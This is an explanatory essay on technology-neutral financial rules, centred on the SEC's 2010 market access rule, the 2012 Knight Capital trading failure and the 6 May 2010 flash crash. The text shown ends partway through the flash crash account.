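# Technology-neutral rules and automated markets: where they broke down, and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

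## What technology-neutral rules are and how an automated order reaches the market

Technology neutrality is the principle that a rule should apply in the same way whatever technology people use for the regulated activity. For example, a technology-neutral fraud law covers letters, telephone calls and websites alike. The European Union made the principle part of its telecommunications law in 2002 and has since extended it across its digital policy. Financial regulators usually follow it too, so a trading firm's duties stay the same when it replaces a person with a computer program.

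Regulators have not always kept to technology-neutral rules. Between 2010 and 2018, US and European authorities several times wrote rules aimed at automated trading and the computer systems that markets run on. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives. Each also proposed another such rule and later withdrew it.

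### Two senses of neutrality

People who praise technology neutrality often mean different things by it. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) criticises this ambiguity and questions whether the principle is as obviously desirable as people assume. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) separates the meanings, two of which matter most for financial markets. A rule is neutral in scope if its coverage does not depend on whether a person or a machine acts. It is neutral in means if it sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Economists call this second kind of rule a performance standard, as opposed to a design standard, which prescribes the equipment or method.

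A hypothetical rule shows how the two differ. Suppose a regulator worries about mistaken orders, such as an order for ten million shares from a trader who wanted ten thousand. It could write the rule in four ways.

| Wording | Neutral in scope? | Neutral in means? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm must keep mistaken orders from reaching an exchange. | Yes | Yes |
| A firm must pass every order through an automatic size check before it reaches an exchange. | Yes | No |
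| A firm that trades by computer program must keep mistaken orders from reaching an exchange. | No | Yes |
| A firm that trades by computer program must pass its orders through an automatic size check. | No | No |

Only the first wording is neutral throughout. The other three are special rules, because each either names a technology in its scope or requires a particular technical control. The second requires every firm to use a specific piece of software, although its author could fairly call it technology-neutral because it treats typed and computer-generated orders identically. A requirement that a supervisor initial every order would also be neutral in scope, but it would put any firm that sends thousands of orders a second out of business.

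Rules with equal scope can also produce unequal results. The EU's 2002 telecommunications framework applied one competition test to every kind of network, but the markets differed. Maxwell and Bourreau point out that Europe's mobile operators mostly escaped economic regulation of their retail services, while the old fixed-line companies carried heavy obligations, some of which applied only to copper networks.

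### Why lawmakers want neutral rules

Legislatures usually write technology-neutral rules so that they last, since statutes are rarely revised and one that names a device can become outdated when the device does. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so Congress did not have to amend it just because someone invented a new way to store a song. Courts can also apply much older language to new technology. Leenes, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, describes how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands had to decide whether a provision that protected property covered electricity. Based on the provision's purpose, the judges reasoned that the law could protect electricity like any other asset because it has value and people can control and transfer it.

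Another worry is that governments will choose winners. For Kamecke and Koerber (2008), the principle means that the market, rather than the state, should decide which technologies succeed. Maxwell and Bourreau treat this as a separate meaning of neutrality. Their example is GSM, the single mobile telephone standard that European governments imposed in the 1990s because they wanted a continental market in handsets. They leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better. In their view, the case for neutrality grows with uncertainty about where a technology is going, since a regulator is then more likely to choose wrongly.

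Finally, a neutral rule is harder to dodge by relabelling. If the law burdens one technique, a firm can switch to another that does the same thing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites the EU's legislation on genetically modified organisms as an example and uses the legal scholar Dan Burk's term for the resulting products, "perverse innovations". Similarly, a rule for "algorithmic trading" would lead to disputes over whether a trader who presses a button to release a program's suggested order is trading algorithmically.

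This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people engineer their way around neutral rules too. The American company Aereo sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. It used a bank of tiny antennas, each assigned to a single subscriber, instead of one large antenna, so that it could argue that it was not giving a "public" performance under the Copyright Act. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014. Justice Breyer's majority opinion treated Aereo as a cable company because of what customers received, while Justice Scalia's dissent treated the transmissions as private because of how the equipment worked. The neutral statute did stop the workaround, but its wording did not settle which of these views to take.

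Financial policy has tended to accept technology neutrality with an exception. Australia's Murray Inquiry, a 2014 review of the country's financial system, recommended rules that focus on outcomes. According to Law.asia's *Technology neutrality*, it also allowed technology-specific rules where a common technical standard would make the whole system more efficient, subject to later review.

### What neutral rules cost

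A rule that must fit every technology has to be general, which leaves firms unsure what it requires. Koops (2006) centred his analysis on this problem in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, arguing that legislation should abstract from particular technologies enough to last, but not so much that it fails to give adequate legal certainty. The right level of abstraction depends on factors such as the rule's purpose, how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need legal certainty. A firm told to achieve a result may not know when it has complied, as it would if told to install a component, and small firms suffer most from this vagueness. Maxwell and Bourreau add that results can be costly for a regulator to verify. They doubt that performance standards suit cases where compliance is hard to check and failure is very dangerous, such as nuclear power stations.

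When lawmakers write general rules, they also leave another body to decide whether technical details matter. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, treats this delegation as the feature that all versions of technology neutrality share. In finance, that body may be a regulator's staff, an exchange, a court, or the compliance department of the firm that the rule is supposed to restrain.

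A subtler cost of technology-neutral rules is that their drafters may have made assumptions that new technology does not fit. The Canadian copyright scholar Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, distinguishes real neutrality from "technology blindness", in which the law applies identical words to old and new technologies and ignores differences that change the words' effect. US securities law has an example. Since 1964 the SEC has been able to sanction a broker-dealer (a firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself) for failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks the law. The rule does not mention technology, but its drafters assumed that firms would be supervising a person, who can be trained, questioned and dismissed, and who acts at a speed that a manager can follow. A firm does not escape the rule by using software, because regulators can still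 examine how it supervised the employees who wrote and ran the program. But that inquiry is about the employees, and only indirectly about what the program did in the half-second that mattered.

Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) made the broadest attack on the principle, calling it "often self-defeating". His evidence was US copyright law, which has needed constant revision despite four decades of neutral default rules. He argued that legislators cannot foresee the drawbacks of applying an old rule to a new invention. Doubtful cases multiply as the statute ages, and Congress is less inclined to update a law that looks durable. Outcomes come to depend, as in Aereo's case, on whether a judge looks at how the machine works or at its output. Equal treatment may also protect incumbents whose business the old rule was built around. Greenberg proposed writing laws for known technologies,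 with some neutrality within each category, and having courts and agencies decide how new technologies fit.

Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, accepted much of the criticism of technology-neutral rules but rejected narrower categories as the remedy, because they also have unclear boundaries. A park that bans skateboards instead of vehicles must still decide about the Segway, and a statute with many narrow categories has several such boundaries instead of one. A judge comparing a new device with a listed one still has to choose whether to look at how it works or what effects it has. Linford's point seems right about courts, which see disputes one at a time and years late. It applies less to agencies that can rewrite their own rules and demand data from the firms they regulate, as financial regulators usually can.

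A more recent test case, the EU's AI Act, gives some support for mixing the two approaches. Its drafters first regulated AI by its uses, then added provisions specifically for general-purpose models. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, concluded that the departures from neutrality made the law more likely to last because they covered systems that a use-by-use scheme would have missed. The law had been in force for about a year, so he was judging its coverage on paper, but his conclusion still weakens the assumption that specific rules always become outdated fastest. Koops had already suggested how to combine the approaches, with abstract duties at the top, concrete rules beneath them, and periodic evaluation of both.

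US securities regulation has roughly that shape, and much of it attaches to the journey of a single order.

### The path of an order

When a customer taps "buy" on a phone for 100 shares of a listed company, the order goes to a broker rather than directly to the market. The SEC's *Executing an Order* explains to investors that the broker then decides where to send it. From the time it receives the order, the broker-dealer, a registered firm, is responsible for it. The firm must supervise its business and seek the best execution reasonably available, though the customer remains liable for fraud or manipulation. Nearly every firm that deals with the public also belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members under the SEC's oversight. FINRA requires a qualified supervisor to review the firm's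 transactions and document the review in writing, but the review typically happens after the trade and may concentrate on riskier transactions.

A generation ago, a salesperson took the order by telephone and wrote a ticket, and a clerk or order-desk trader handled the ticket before the order left the firm. Today software checks the customer's account and passes the order on.

A program called a smart order router then usually chooses the market, as a trader on the order desk once did. It may send the order to an exchange, to an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at quoted prices and may pay the broker for the order. The broker may also fill the order from its own inventory. The duty of best execution still applies, in a form that suits automation. The broker must assess its customers' orders in the aggregate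 and periodically compare the prices and speed that competing markets offer, but it need not study each order individually.

A broker also remains responsible for an order it hands to another firm's software. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* address "not held" orders, whose timing and price the customer leaves to the broker's judgement. If the broker adjusts the settings of another firm's trading algorithm in ways that could affect where or how such an order executes, it is exercising discretion and must report the venues to which that firm sends the order.

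If the router picks an exchange, a matching engine pairs the order with the best opposite one, usually ranking orders by price and then by time of arrival. Exchanges are self-regulatory organisations too. They admit only broker-dealers as members and must enforce the securities laws and their own rules against those members, so an exchange has authority over a customer only through the member whose name is on the order. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a broker used to carry the order to a specialist, a trader who kept the list of waiting orders in that stock and had a duty to maintain a fair and orderly market. The exchange began sending small orders to the specialist electronically in 1976, well before it automated the specialist's work, so automation replaced people gradually and at different points along the order's path.

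The trade then goes to a clearing agency, which for US shares is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). NSCC becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and completes the trade if one side defaults, according to DTCC's *NSCC Market Risk*. Its claim is on the member firm that cleared the trade, whoever placed the order. NSCC also nets trades, so a firm that buys 1,000 shares of a company and sells 900 on the same day receives only 100. According to DTCC's *National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC)*, netting cuts the value of payments by an average of 98% a day. Cash and ownership change hands one business day after the trade. Risk staff watch members' positions, and NSCC reassesses the collateral it holds every 15 minutes. These checks happen after the trade, so clearing protects the other side from a default but does not stop a mistaken order.

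Futures orders follow a similar but simpler path under the CFTC. A futures contract generally trades only on the exchange that lists it, so the broker does not have to choose where to send the order.

At each step, the law holds a registered firm or a self-regulatory organisation responsible, whether a clerk or a program handled the order. Automation removed a safeguard that nobody had needed to write down. An order clerk would query a purchase of ten million shares for a customer who normally bought a hundred, without a rule requiring it, but software does so only if someone programs it to, and the check takes time that fast traders are reluctant to give up. Some broker-dealers let trading firms send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name with few or no checks, a practice that traders called naked access. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that the trading company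 Knight Capital commissioned, warned that weak real-time controls over such traders could endanger the wider system when the broker-dealer had little capital.

Each later attempt at a special rule raises the same three questions. Which neutral duty already applied to the firm or the market? Why did that duty stop working once programs did the trading? What did the regulator replace it with, or, if it withdrew the proposal, what protection remained? The second question needs the most care, because a breach alone is weak evidence that the duty stopped working. Firms often break sound rules, and the remedy for that is enforcement. Stronger evidence is whether a firm could have known in advance what the duty required, and whether anyone at the firm or the regulator could have seen a failure in time to act on it.

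## The market access rule of 2010 and the Knight Capital failure

Every order that reaches a US exchange carries a market participant identifier, a code that shows which member of the exchange is responsible for it. A hedge fund cannot be a member, so to trade there from its own computers it has to use a broker-dealer's code. During the 2000s more and more brokers let their customers do this, and in January 2010 the SEC proposed a rule to control the risks (SEC, 2010).

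Brokers offered several kinds of market access. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems, so the broker can check them. With sponsored access, the orders bypass those systems and go straight to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private electronic market that matches buyers with sellers. Naked, or "unfiltered", access is sponsored access with no automatic check before the order reaches the market.

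Traders and brokers both gained from sponsored access. The fastest trading systems responded in under a millisecond, so customers wanted to avoid the delay of routing orders through a broker. Sponsored access also let them keep their strategies confidential. Exchanges gave discounts to high-volume members, so a broker could gather many traders under one code and reach a cheaper price tier.

Nobody seems to have known exactly how common naked access was. The SEC's release adopting the final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, cites press reports that the research firm Aite Group estimated sponsored access at 50% of average daily volume in US shares and unfiltered, or naked, access at 38%. A Nasdaq executive thought sponsored access might exceed 15% of his exchange's volume, and the broker Lime Brokerage estimated naked access at 10% to 38% across the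 market.

Brokers were already responsible for these orders, and FINRA told the SEC that its supervision rules required members to monitor customers' orders as well as their own. In practice, a broker that gave naked access might not know what was being traded under its name, and could not stop the orders if it found out. Some brokers took the customer's word that controls were in place. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA's predecessor had published guidance, but the SEC described it as mainly advisory. The SEC approved a stricter Nasdaq rule that same January, but it applied only to Nasdaq, which then postponed it until 360 days after approval.

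### The incidents and the $720 million example

The SEC supported its proposal with four varied incidents, including these three. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each, and the exchange's rules did not let the firm cancel the trade. This was a typing error with no algorithm behind it, but the SEC included it because an automatic comparison with the market price would have blocked the order. On 30 September 2008 a flood of erroneous orders from a single firm sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%, and Nasdaq had to cancel trades and correct the closing values of both Google and the Nasdaq 100 index. On 4 January 2010 mistaken trades took the price of Rambus, a technology company, down by about 35%.

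The case of Southwest Securities fits the SEC's argument best. Southwest gave market access to a smaller broker, which traded far past its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest did not react in time and the trading continued until the close. In September 2009 Southwest announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million. It apparently had no control that stopped orders when the customer reached its limit.

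The SEC thought that far larger accidents were possible. In its example, an algorithm malfunctions and keeps repeating orders at a rate of 1,000 a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20 a share. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders for 36 million shares, worth $720 million.

Each second adds $6 million to the total. A broker with $10 million of capital would have more than that in outstanding orders within two seconds, and no supervisor can read a screen, understand it and telephone the exchange that quickly. The example exaggerates the likely damage, because the $720 million is the value of the orders sent. Some of those orders would never be filled, and the firm could resell whatever it bought. But supervision that starts after the trade would still be too late, and that is when FINRA's members typically reviewed transactions.

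The commissioners voted unanimously for the proposal on 13 January 2010. In the SEC (2010) press release, chairman Mary Schapiro compared unfiltered access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license". The vote came almost four months before the flash crash of 6 May, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. People can easily mistake the rule for a reaction to the crash, because the SEC cited the crash when it adopted the rule on 3 November, and an SEC (2010) press release that month listed the rule beside the measures the agency had taken since May. The crash may have strengthened support for the rule, but the SEC adopted it with only narrow changes from the January text.

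### Rule 15c3-5, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) of the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, defines market access as the ability to trade on an exchange or alternative trading system as a member or subscriber (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The SEC widened its proposed definition after receiving comments. Some alternative trading systems admit customers who are not broker-dealers, and under the original wording no firm would have had to check those customers' orders before they reached the market. The final rule makes the system's operator responsible for those checks.

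Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker-dealer with market access must run a system of checks and supervision "reasonably designed" to contain the financial, legal and operational risks of that business. It must also keep a written description of the controls, which examiners can ask to see.

Paragraph (c) lists what the system must include, starting with two financial controls. A firm must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject orders that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier ones. The SEC (2010) gave the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

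Some firms asked to count only executed trades against the limits. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a dangerous number of open orders before the first execution report comes back. It did let firms discount open orders using a model of how many usually execute, since some strategies cancel nearly all the orders they send. If a customer typically completes one order in twenty, $100 million of its open orders might count as $5 million. The discount is sensible on an ordinary day, but a malfunctioning program may not behave as the model predicts, so the SEC told firms that use such models to keep checking their accuracy.

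A firm that trades in several markets must also keep its limits from adding up to more than it intended. If a customer has a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each. It can let the customer use $400,000 at one exchange when the customer is trading little at another only if its systems track all five together.

The rest of paragraph (c) deals with legal compliance. The controls must block orders that break rules a firm can only satisfy before trading, such as those on trading halts and on marking short sales (sales of borrowed shares). They must also block orders for securities the customer may not trade, keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, and send immediate reports of executions to the broker's surveillance staff. The SEC said that this part required firms to have controls for meeting their existing duties and added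 no new duties about how to trade.

Paragraph (d) requires the broker-dealer to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy software from an outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker can change the settings. Several firms objected. One argued that sophisticated customers' own technology could work just as well, and another that the delay from independent checks "could destroy the business model" for certain trading arrangements. The SEC replied that customers who built the controls would in effect be policing themselves. It allowed one exception. If the customer is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the ultimate client better, the broker with market access can assign it specific compliance checks by written contract, but never the financial limits. The broker with market access remains responsible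 for the result.

Under paragraph (e), the firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Commenters wanted a chief risk officer or an outside firm to certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the most senior manager. Paragraph (f) lets the SEC grant exemptions.

Several commenters wanted the checks placed at the exchanges, so that every order would pass through the same filter. The SEC kept responsibility with the broker, which takes on the immediate financial risk of each order, but let brokers use an exchange's tools if they kept control of the settings. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which a system lets a forbidden order through and immediately sends a cancellation. Staff do not accept this as preventing the order's entry, because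 the order might execute before it is cancelled.

The SEC expected about 1,375 firms to fall under the rule and estimated an average initial cost of $16,000 each for hardware and software. Two commenters thought the SEC's figures for buying the technology from outside suppliers were far too low, and put the cost at more than $1 million and more than $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its averages were low because most firms already complied or nearly did. Knight Capital later concluded that it was one of those firms.

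### How far the rule departs from neutrality

Rule 15c3-5 does not mention algorithms or automated trading. SEC staff confirmed in their 2014 answers that its controls apply to all orders, whether entered by hand or generated by a computer, and an AI agent's orders would fall under the rule too. The rule is therefore neutral in scope but not in means, because a firm has to reject bad orders before they enter the market, and the SEC reads this as a requirement for automated pre-trade controls. This makes it a special rule, like the earlier hypothetical rule that put every order through an automatic size check.

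The rule departs less from technology neutrality than that label suggests. Firms choose their own limits, software and suppliers, and the SEC rejected a "one-size-fits-all" standard. SEC staff also allow manual checks if no electronic system is involved before the trade. For example, a floor broker who receives an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person can check it manually. Once an order enters a trading system, the check has to be automatic.

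The SEC could have achieved much the same result with a neutral performance standard, such as requiring firms to stop any order over their limit before it reaches the market, which only software can do in electronic markets. Explicitly requiring automated controls made the obligation more certain. Otherwise, a broker could have argued that an experienced employee watching positions on a screen was reasonable supervision, and a court might have agreed. Brokers were already responsible for the orders, so the requirement to use automated controls was most of what the SEC added.

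The SEC had automated trading in mind when it wrote the rule. Its guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, explains that the rule addresses risks from "automated, rapid electronic trading strategies". The SEC chose a broad scope, although some firms had argued that the rule should cover only unfiltered sponsored access because ordinary brokerage posed less risk. Other commenters replied that a broker's own trading desk should not face lighter controls than its customers. The SEC agreed with them, reasoning that credit limits, errors and legal breaches matter whoever the order is for. Within two years, a broker's own order router failed with no unfiltered access involved, which supported the SEC's reasoning.

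### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It had commissioned the paper mentioned earlier that warned about weak real-time controls over naked access. The account of what went wrong comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

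The fault lay in SMARS, a program that routed Knight's orders to the markets. SMARS filled a customer's "parent" order by sending out smaller "child" orders, such as ten orders of 100 shares each for a parent order of 1,000. An old function within SMARS, called Power Peg, did the same job and kept a running count of shares so that it would stop once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg could now send child orders indefinitely, but no one noticed because it was not in use.

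The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a program for retail orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that Knight's customers could take part. To switch the new code on, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker in an order) that had once activated Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time.

Knight began installing the new version on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no one did. The flag now started the new program on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

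The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when customers' pre-market orders led Knight's systems to send staff automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading started, the eighth server processed 212 small retail orders. It kept sending child orders for each one because it no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight's price check did not help because it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction.

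Senior staff saw within moments of the open that large positions were building up in account 33, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. Suspecting the new code, the team removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem much worse, because those servers still held Power Peg and began to do what the eighth was doing.

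After about 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million shares for each small customer order. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold across 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought across the other 74. It had also disturbed market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

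Knight lost over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The following July, Knight's parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO. To settle the SEC's case, Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls.

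Knight's router traded about 147,000 shares a second on average, roughly half the rate of the hypothetical algorithm in the SEC's $720 million example. But Knight took 45 minutes to stop its router, while the SEC's example assumed two minutes.

### When a firm-wide limit would have stopped the orders

Suppose Knight had installed the capital limit that the rule required, with a firm-wide cap of $100 million that automatically blocked further orders. The time at which the cap would have blocked orders can only be estimated, because the SEC's order gives the final positions but not how they grew minute by minute. The figures below assume that the cap counted the gross value of the unwanted positions, purchases plus short sales, and that Knight's normal business used none of it.

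The final total was $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion). If it had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, at about $2.5 million a second, Knight would have reached $100 million after about 41 seconds.

Assuming a steady rate probably makes the cap look more effective than it would have been, because the faulty code ran on one server at first and on more later. If every server traded at the same speed, the early rate would have been an eighth of the later one, and the answer would depend on when the technicians removed the new code.

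| Assumption about the build-up | Time to reach $100 million | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate for 45 minutes | 41 seconds | 7 minutes |
| One server for the first half, eight for the second | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| The least favourable moment for the switch to eight servers | 5 minutes | 26 minutes |

So a $100 million cap would have stopped the orders within five minutes. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, and the same percentage of $100 million is roughly $7 million. The loss might well have been lower, because smaller positions move prices less. Under the rule, orders also count when a firm enters them, before they execute, so a compliant control would have stopped them a little sooner than these times.

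The weakest assumption is that Knight could have run its normal business under a $100 million cap. It handled a tenth of US share trading and might have needed a cap of $1 billion, which the table's third column shows. At that level, the cap could have taken 7 to 26 minutes to work and left a loss of around $70 million. Firm-wide limits have to be high enough for the busiest day, so they are a poor defence against an error in one program.

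A narrower limit would have worked much better. Knight had already assigned the 33 Account a gross limit of $2 million, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At the steady rate, the positions passed that limit in less than a second, and even on the least favourable assumption in under seven seconds. Comparing the shares leaving SMARS with the shares customers had ordered, as the SEC suggested, would have caught the fault as soon as the first order overfilled.

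### What the rule had not secured

The market access rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed. Firms had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November. Knight had assessed itself, written its procedures and obtained its chief executive's signature, but the SEC found a breach at nearly every one of these steps.

| Requirement of the rule | What Knight had on 1 August 2012 |
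|---|---|
| Capital limits that reject orders | A screen, called PMON, that showed positions after the trades, raised no alarms, did not display the limits and ran late when volumes were high |
| Controls that block erroneous orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what came out of it |
| Written description of the controls | A document that omitted one major trading desk until July 2012 |
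| Regular reviews of effectiveness | Reviews that never asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
| Chief executive's certification of compliance | A signed statement that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's chief executive did not notice the wrong wording in the certification and believed that he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him beforehand, also believing that they were certifying compliance. The problem went back to Knight's first assessment in 2011, when compliance staff and the business and technology teams listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that these worked as intended. Without looking for missing controls, they concluded that the firm satisfied the rule.

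Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate live quotes on Monday morning, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons.

The market access rule was clear on the capital limit, so Knight's breach was a reason to enforce it. The rule requires a firm to reject orders that would exceed the threshold, which a monitoring screen cannot do. Knight could have known this in 2011 from reading the rule's text.

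Other parts of the case are harder on the firm, because Rule 15c3-5 does not mention how to install software, what to do with unused code or when to disconnect a failing system. The SEC drew requirements on all three from the general duty in paragraph (b), and argued that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. It probably could have, but the need for one is easier to see after a server has been missed. Still, a list of specific controls drawn up in 2010 is unlikely to have included "delete old code", so only the general duty could have covered the original mistake. The automatic limit would have contained the damage whatever the mistake had been. Knight needed both, which supports the mixture of abstract duties and concrete requirements that Koops recommended.

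A larger fine would probably not have made much difference. The $12 million penalty was under 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost, and a firm facing a loss that size has every reason to avoid it. Knight seems to have lacked knowledge of its own systems more than motivation. The rule left the checking to the firm, and although examiners could ask for the paperwork, nobody outside had to test the controls before they were needed. Regulation SCI, the SEC's later requirements for the computer systems behind the markets, did not close this gap for firms like Knight. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out, while the regulation was still a proposal, that it would cover only broker-dealers that ran large enough alternative trading systems.

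### Enforcement and amendments since Knight

The case against Knight was the SEC's first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), but exchanges had already disciplined members for similar failures. WilmerHale cites Nasdaq's action against Jefferies in December 2011 and the Chicago Board Options Exchange's action against Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

FINRA has since put more weight on testing. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2022 examination report, describes periodic tests of a firm's controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification. Such tests are closer to what Knight needed than an inventory. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it, so part of the supervision now falls on those who write the programs.

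It is uncertain how vigorously regulators will enforce the rule. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and FINRA Enforcement Trends for Broker-Dealers* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement activity fell in 2025 as leadership changed and staff left, and that the agency refocused on fraud against retail investors. The law firm still lists trading practices among the main risks for broker-dealers.

The rule's text has barely changed over the same period. In July 2025 the SEC published *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) to begin renewing the approval it needs to keep collecting paperwork under the rule. PRIA's summary of that notice, *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025), reports the SEC's estimate that 500 firms each spend about 160 hours a year, compared with the 1,375 firms the SEC expected in 2010.

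In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, the trade-through rule, which generally stops a market from executing a trade at a worse price than another market is displaying. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the market access rule. The original text of the market access rule mentions Rule 611 only in paragraph (b), which excuses brokers from most of the checks when they forward orders between markets on an exchange's behalf. The repeal would leave that exception without its main purpose, but the limits on what a broker can send to the market do not depend on Rule 611.

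## The 2010 flash crash, trading halts and the consolidated audit trail

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The market access rule would have done little to prevent this. Its checks stop orders that look mistaken or exceed a firm's limits. The order at the centre of the official account was deliberate, within its owner's means, and sent to the market in small pieces. The damage came from the combined actions of many firms' programs. Regulators responded with trading halts and price limits for the whole market, and a plan to record every order in a single database.

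### Twenty minutes on 6 May

The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published their main account of the crash on 30 September 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints its executive summary. The account starts in the futures market with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-Minis as insurance, because it gains on the contracts if the index falls. Each contract was then worth about $55,000, and all of them traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

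Investors were worried that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%, and buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Officials told the New York Times that the company was Waddell & Reed.

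The company had made a sale at least that large within the previous year. That sale took more than five hours for the first 75,000 contracts, with people entering some of the orders and several algorithms that factored in price and time entering the rest. This time the company used one algorithm, instructed only to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. The instruction set no minimum price or duration, and the algorithm finished in about 20 minutes.

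High-frequency traders, whose programs send many orders very quickly and hold positions only briefly, probably bought most of the first contracts. They built up a net position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares or index funds against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Both markets fell about 3% in those four minutes.

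With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms began trading with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all the trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staff report called this a "hot-potato" effect. Buy orders in the E-Mini market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

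At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, called stop logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Stop logic pauses trading when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders that would move the price more than a set distance (six index points for the E-Mini). Stop-loss orders are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Buyers returned in those five seconds and the price began to recover.

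Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Most firms that quote share prices had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market before trading again. Each safeguard made sense for the individual firm, but many took effect at about the same time and removed the buyers everyone else was relying on. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

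Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors, and some could be filled only at stub quotes. These were prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted because exchange rules required them to offer to buy and sell at all times, even when they did not want to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent.

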